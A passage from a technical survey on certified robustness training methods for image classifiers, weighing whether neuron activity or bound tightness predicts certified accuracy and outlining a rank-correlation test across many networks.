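The number of active neurons doesn't rank training methods consistently either. An unperturbed image activates fewer neurons in certified networks than in ordinary ones, which Shi and colleagues considered harmful. But on MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS switches off more neurons than IBP and still certifies more images (98.50% against 98.25%, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03). At ε = 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active than IBP does. Mao and colleagues suggest that the better methods adapt the number of active neurons to the task.

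In the later study, propagation tightness had a perfect negative correlation with certified accuracy at the smaller perturbation size on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It had no clear relationship with certified accuracy at the larger sizes, so the positive correlation at 8/255 in the earlier study of four methods may not be reliable.

### A proper test of a predictor

A convincing test would specify the measure before anyone trains a network, including which layers it covers, how it computes bounds or draws perturbations, and how it corrects for rescaling. Otherwise an experimenter could try many versions and report only the one that best fits the results.

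The networks should vary in every way that a user might want to compare. Six training methods, five settings for each and five seeds per setting would give 150 networks. The experimenter would compute the measure on one set of images and certified accuracy on another set not used for tuning, with the same strong verifier throughout. All networks should be tested on the same images, because images differ greatly in difficulty. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 2,350 were not certified at ε = 2/255 for any of the six networks in the table above. Mao and colleagues calculate that there would be only 35 such images if the networks failed independently.

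The score would be a rank correlation. Kendall's version is the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The experimenter should calculate it among networks with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, so that a measure can't score well just by tracking accuracy. Differences in seed, setting and training method should each get a separate score, since a measure may work for one and fail for another. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* did this kind of analysis for 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Most of the measures worked well when the amount of training data changed, but none worked reliably when width or depth changed.

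Small collections of networks can't support such conclusions. A useless measure will put four networks in perfect order one time in 24.

A neuron measure should also have to outperform alternatives that need less computation, such as ordinary accuracy and a fast verifier. Kaulen and colleagues came closest to publishing such a test when they checked their own search, which used fast verifiers, up to CROWN, instead of a complete one. Across 12 combinations of method and benchmark, the rank correlation between the fast and complete results averaged 0.76. It was 1.00 for IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Each combination had between 2 and 13 networks, all from a Pareto front. On a front, ordinary accuracy falls whenever certified accuracy rises, so ranking these networks by ordinary accuracy, lowest first, would have predicted the complete results exactly as well as running CROWN.

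The full test looks computationally feasible. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. At that rate, certifying 150 networks on 1,000 images each would take roughly 300 hours.

No published study appears to have run such a test for neuron stability or variance. Liu and colleagues did part of it by comparing networks with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, but they covered few networks. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) is large enough, with 15 measures that take little compute, 6,466 architectures and three image datasets, but it compares the measures with ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Measures based on the network's gradients with respect to its input were among the best predictors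 in that study, especially for a simple one-step attack.

Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks would make a good first test of whether the number of unstable neurons predicts certified robustness. They have the same architecture, training method and ordinary accuracy, yet their certified results differ by up to 83 points. Counting unstable neurons in all ten would take minutes.
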